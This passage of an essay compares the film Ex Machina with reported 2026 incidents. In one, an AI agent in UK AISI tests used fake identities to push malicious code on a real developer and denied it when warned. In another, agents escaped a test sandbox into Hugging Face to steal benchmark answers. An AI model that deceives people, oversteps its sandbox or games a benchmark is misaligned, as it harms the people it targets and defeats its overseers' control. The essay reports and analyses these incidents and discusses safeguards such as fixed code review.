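A bystander read the code and warned publicly that it was malicious. The agent denied this and tried again with altered versions. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one of the agent's protests: "I don't think your warning is fair." The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

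AISI said it had never before seen unprompted deception this severe against a real person. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic published its own assessment in October, calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

This is the best support so far for the film's central idea that a machine with a goal may decide to deceive the person standing in its way. The agent adapted its story to its target and changed it when someone objected, as Ava might have. But it never feigned affection, as Ava did with her one lonely visitor. It pretended to be several people with no stake in the matter, because it wanted strangers to accept a piece of code, and a maintainer is more likely to trust an independent reviewer than an admirer.

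The agent's goal, to complete the exercise, also came from AISI. The agent itself chose to use deceit, but not to serve Anthropic or to become free. The Hacker News reports that the agents never tried to leave AISI's testing environment. SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests* quotes Denis Calderone, a security executive, who thinks the agent was neither good nor evil and that fake identities were simply "paths to completing the objective". Nathan describes Ava's methods similarly.

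AISI has admitted that its choices "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. That applies much more strongly to Nathan, who wanted the manipulation to happen, whereas AISI hadn't directed the agent at anyone and didn't expect what it did.

It is also unclear how the agent saw the developers. iTnews reports that in its written reasoning the agent judged the website to be "genuinely real", yet it seems to have decided that the developers it was trying to fool were part of the test. Ava may have seen Caleb similarly, since he came to her as part of a test.

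### Getting out without asking anyone

Agents that summer also used technical methods that didn't require persuading anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Thubron writes that they exploited a previously unknown flaw, and that the campaign lasted more than four days and also compromised accounts on four other services. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol likewise tried to reach its target through outside services by purely technical means, but failed.

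Thubron says the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a benchmark. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how they would be scored. On either account, they were pursuing a good test result, which does not resemble Ava's wish to stand at a busy intersection and watch people.

The film may give its viewers too much comfort in this respect, because its AI can escape only if a human gives in, and a firm enough man could have stopped it. An AI that can get through the software by itself has less need of human help. Ava has some of this ability, since she worked out how to overload the power supply on her own. But she still needed Caleb to change what the doors did in a power cut, and a better programmer in her position might not have needed him at all.

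The film also suggests the wrong warning signs. A viewer who learned from Ava how to spot a deceptive AI would watch for loneliness, charm and resentment of its makers. In the published accounts, the agent that deceived the maintainer showed none of these. It posed as a helpful contributor and offered a useful repair, as an honest contributor would. The companion apps do sound lonely, but that most likely benefits a business that wants its customers to stay.

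Garland's film is more accurate about the conditions in which deception succeeds. Caleb can consult only Nathan, who lies to him, and Yudkowsky's gatekeeper can't consult anyone. The maintainer was working in public, where a stranger could read the code and tell him what was wrong with it. One case can't prove that this made the difference, and he might have refused anyway. But SC Media also quotes Justin Beals, who runs a security company, advising firms to check every code contribution by a fixed procedure, whoever sends it, because the next reviewer may be less alert. Nathan could have required a second person's approval before anyone reprogrammed the locks, but he was unwilling to let another person know that Ava existed.
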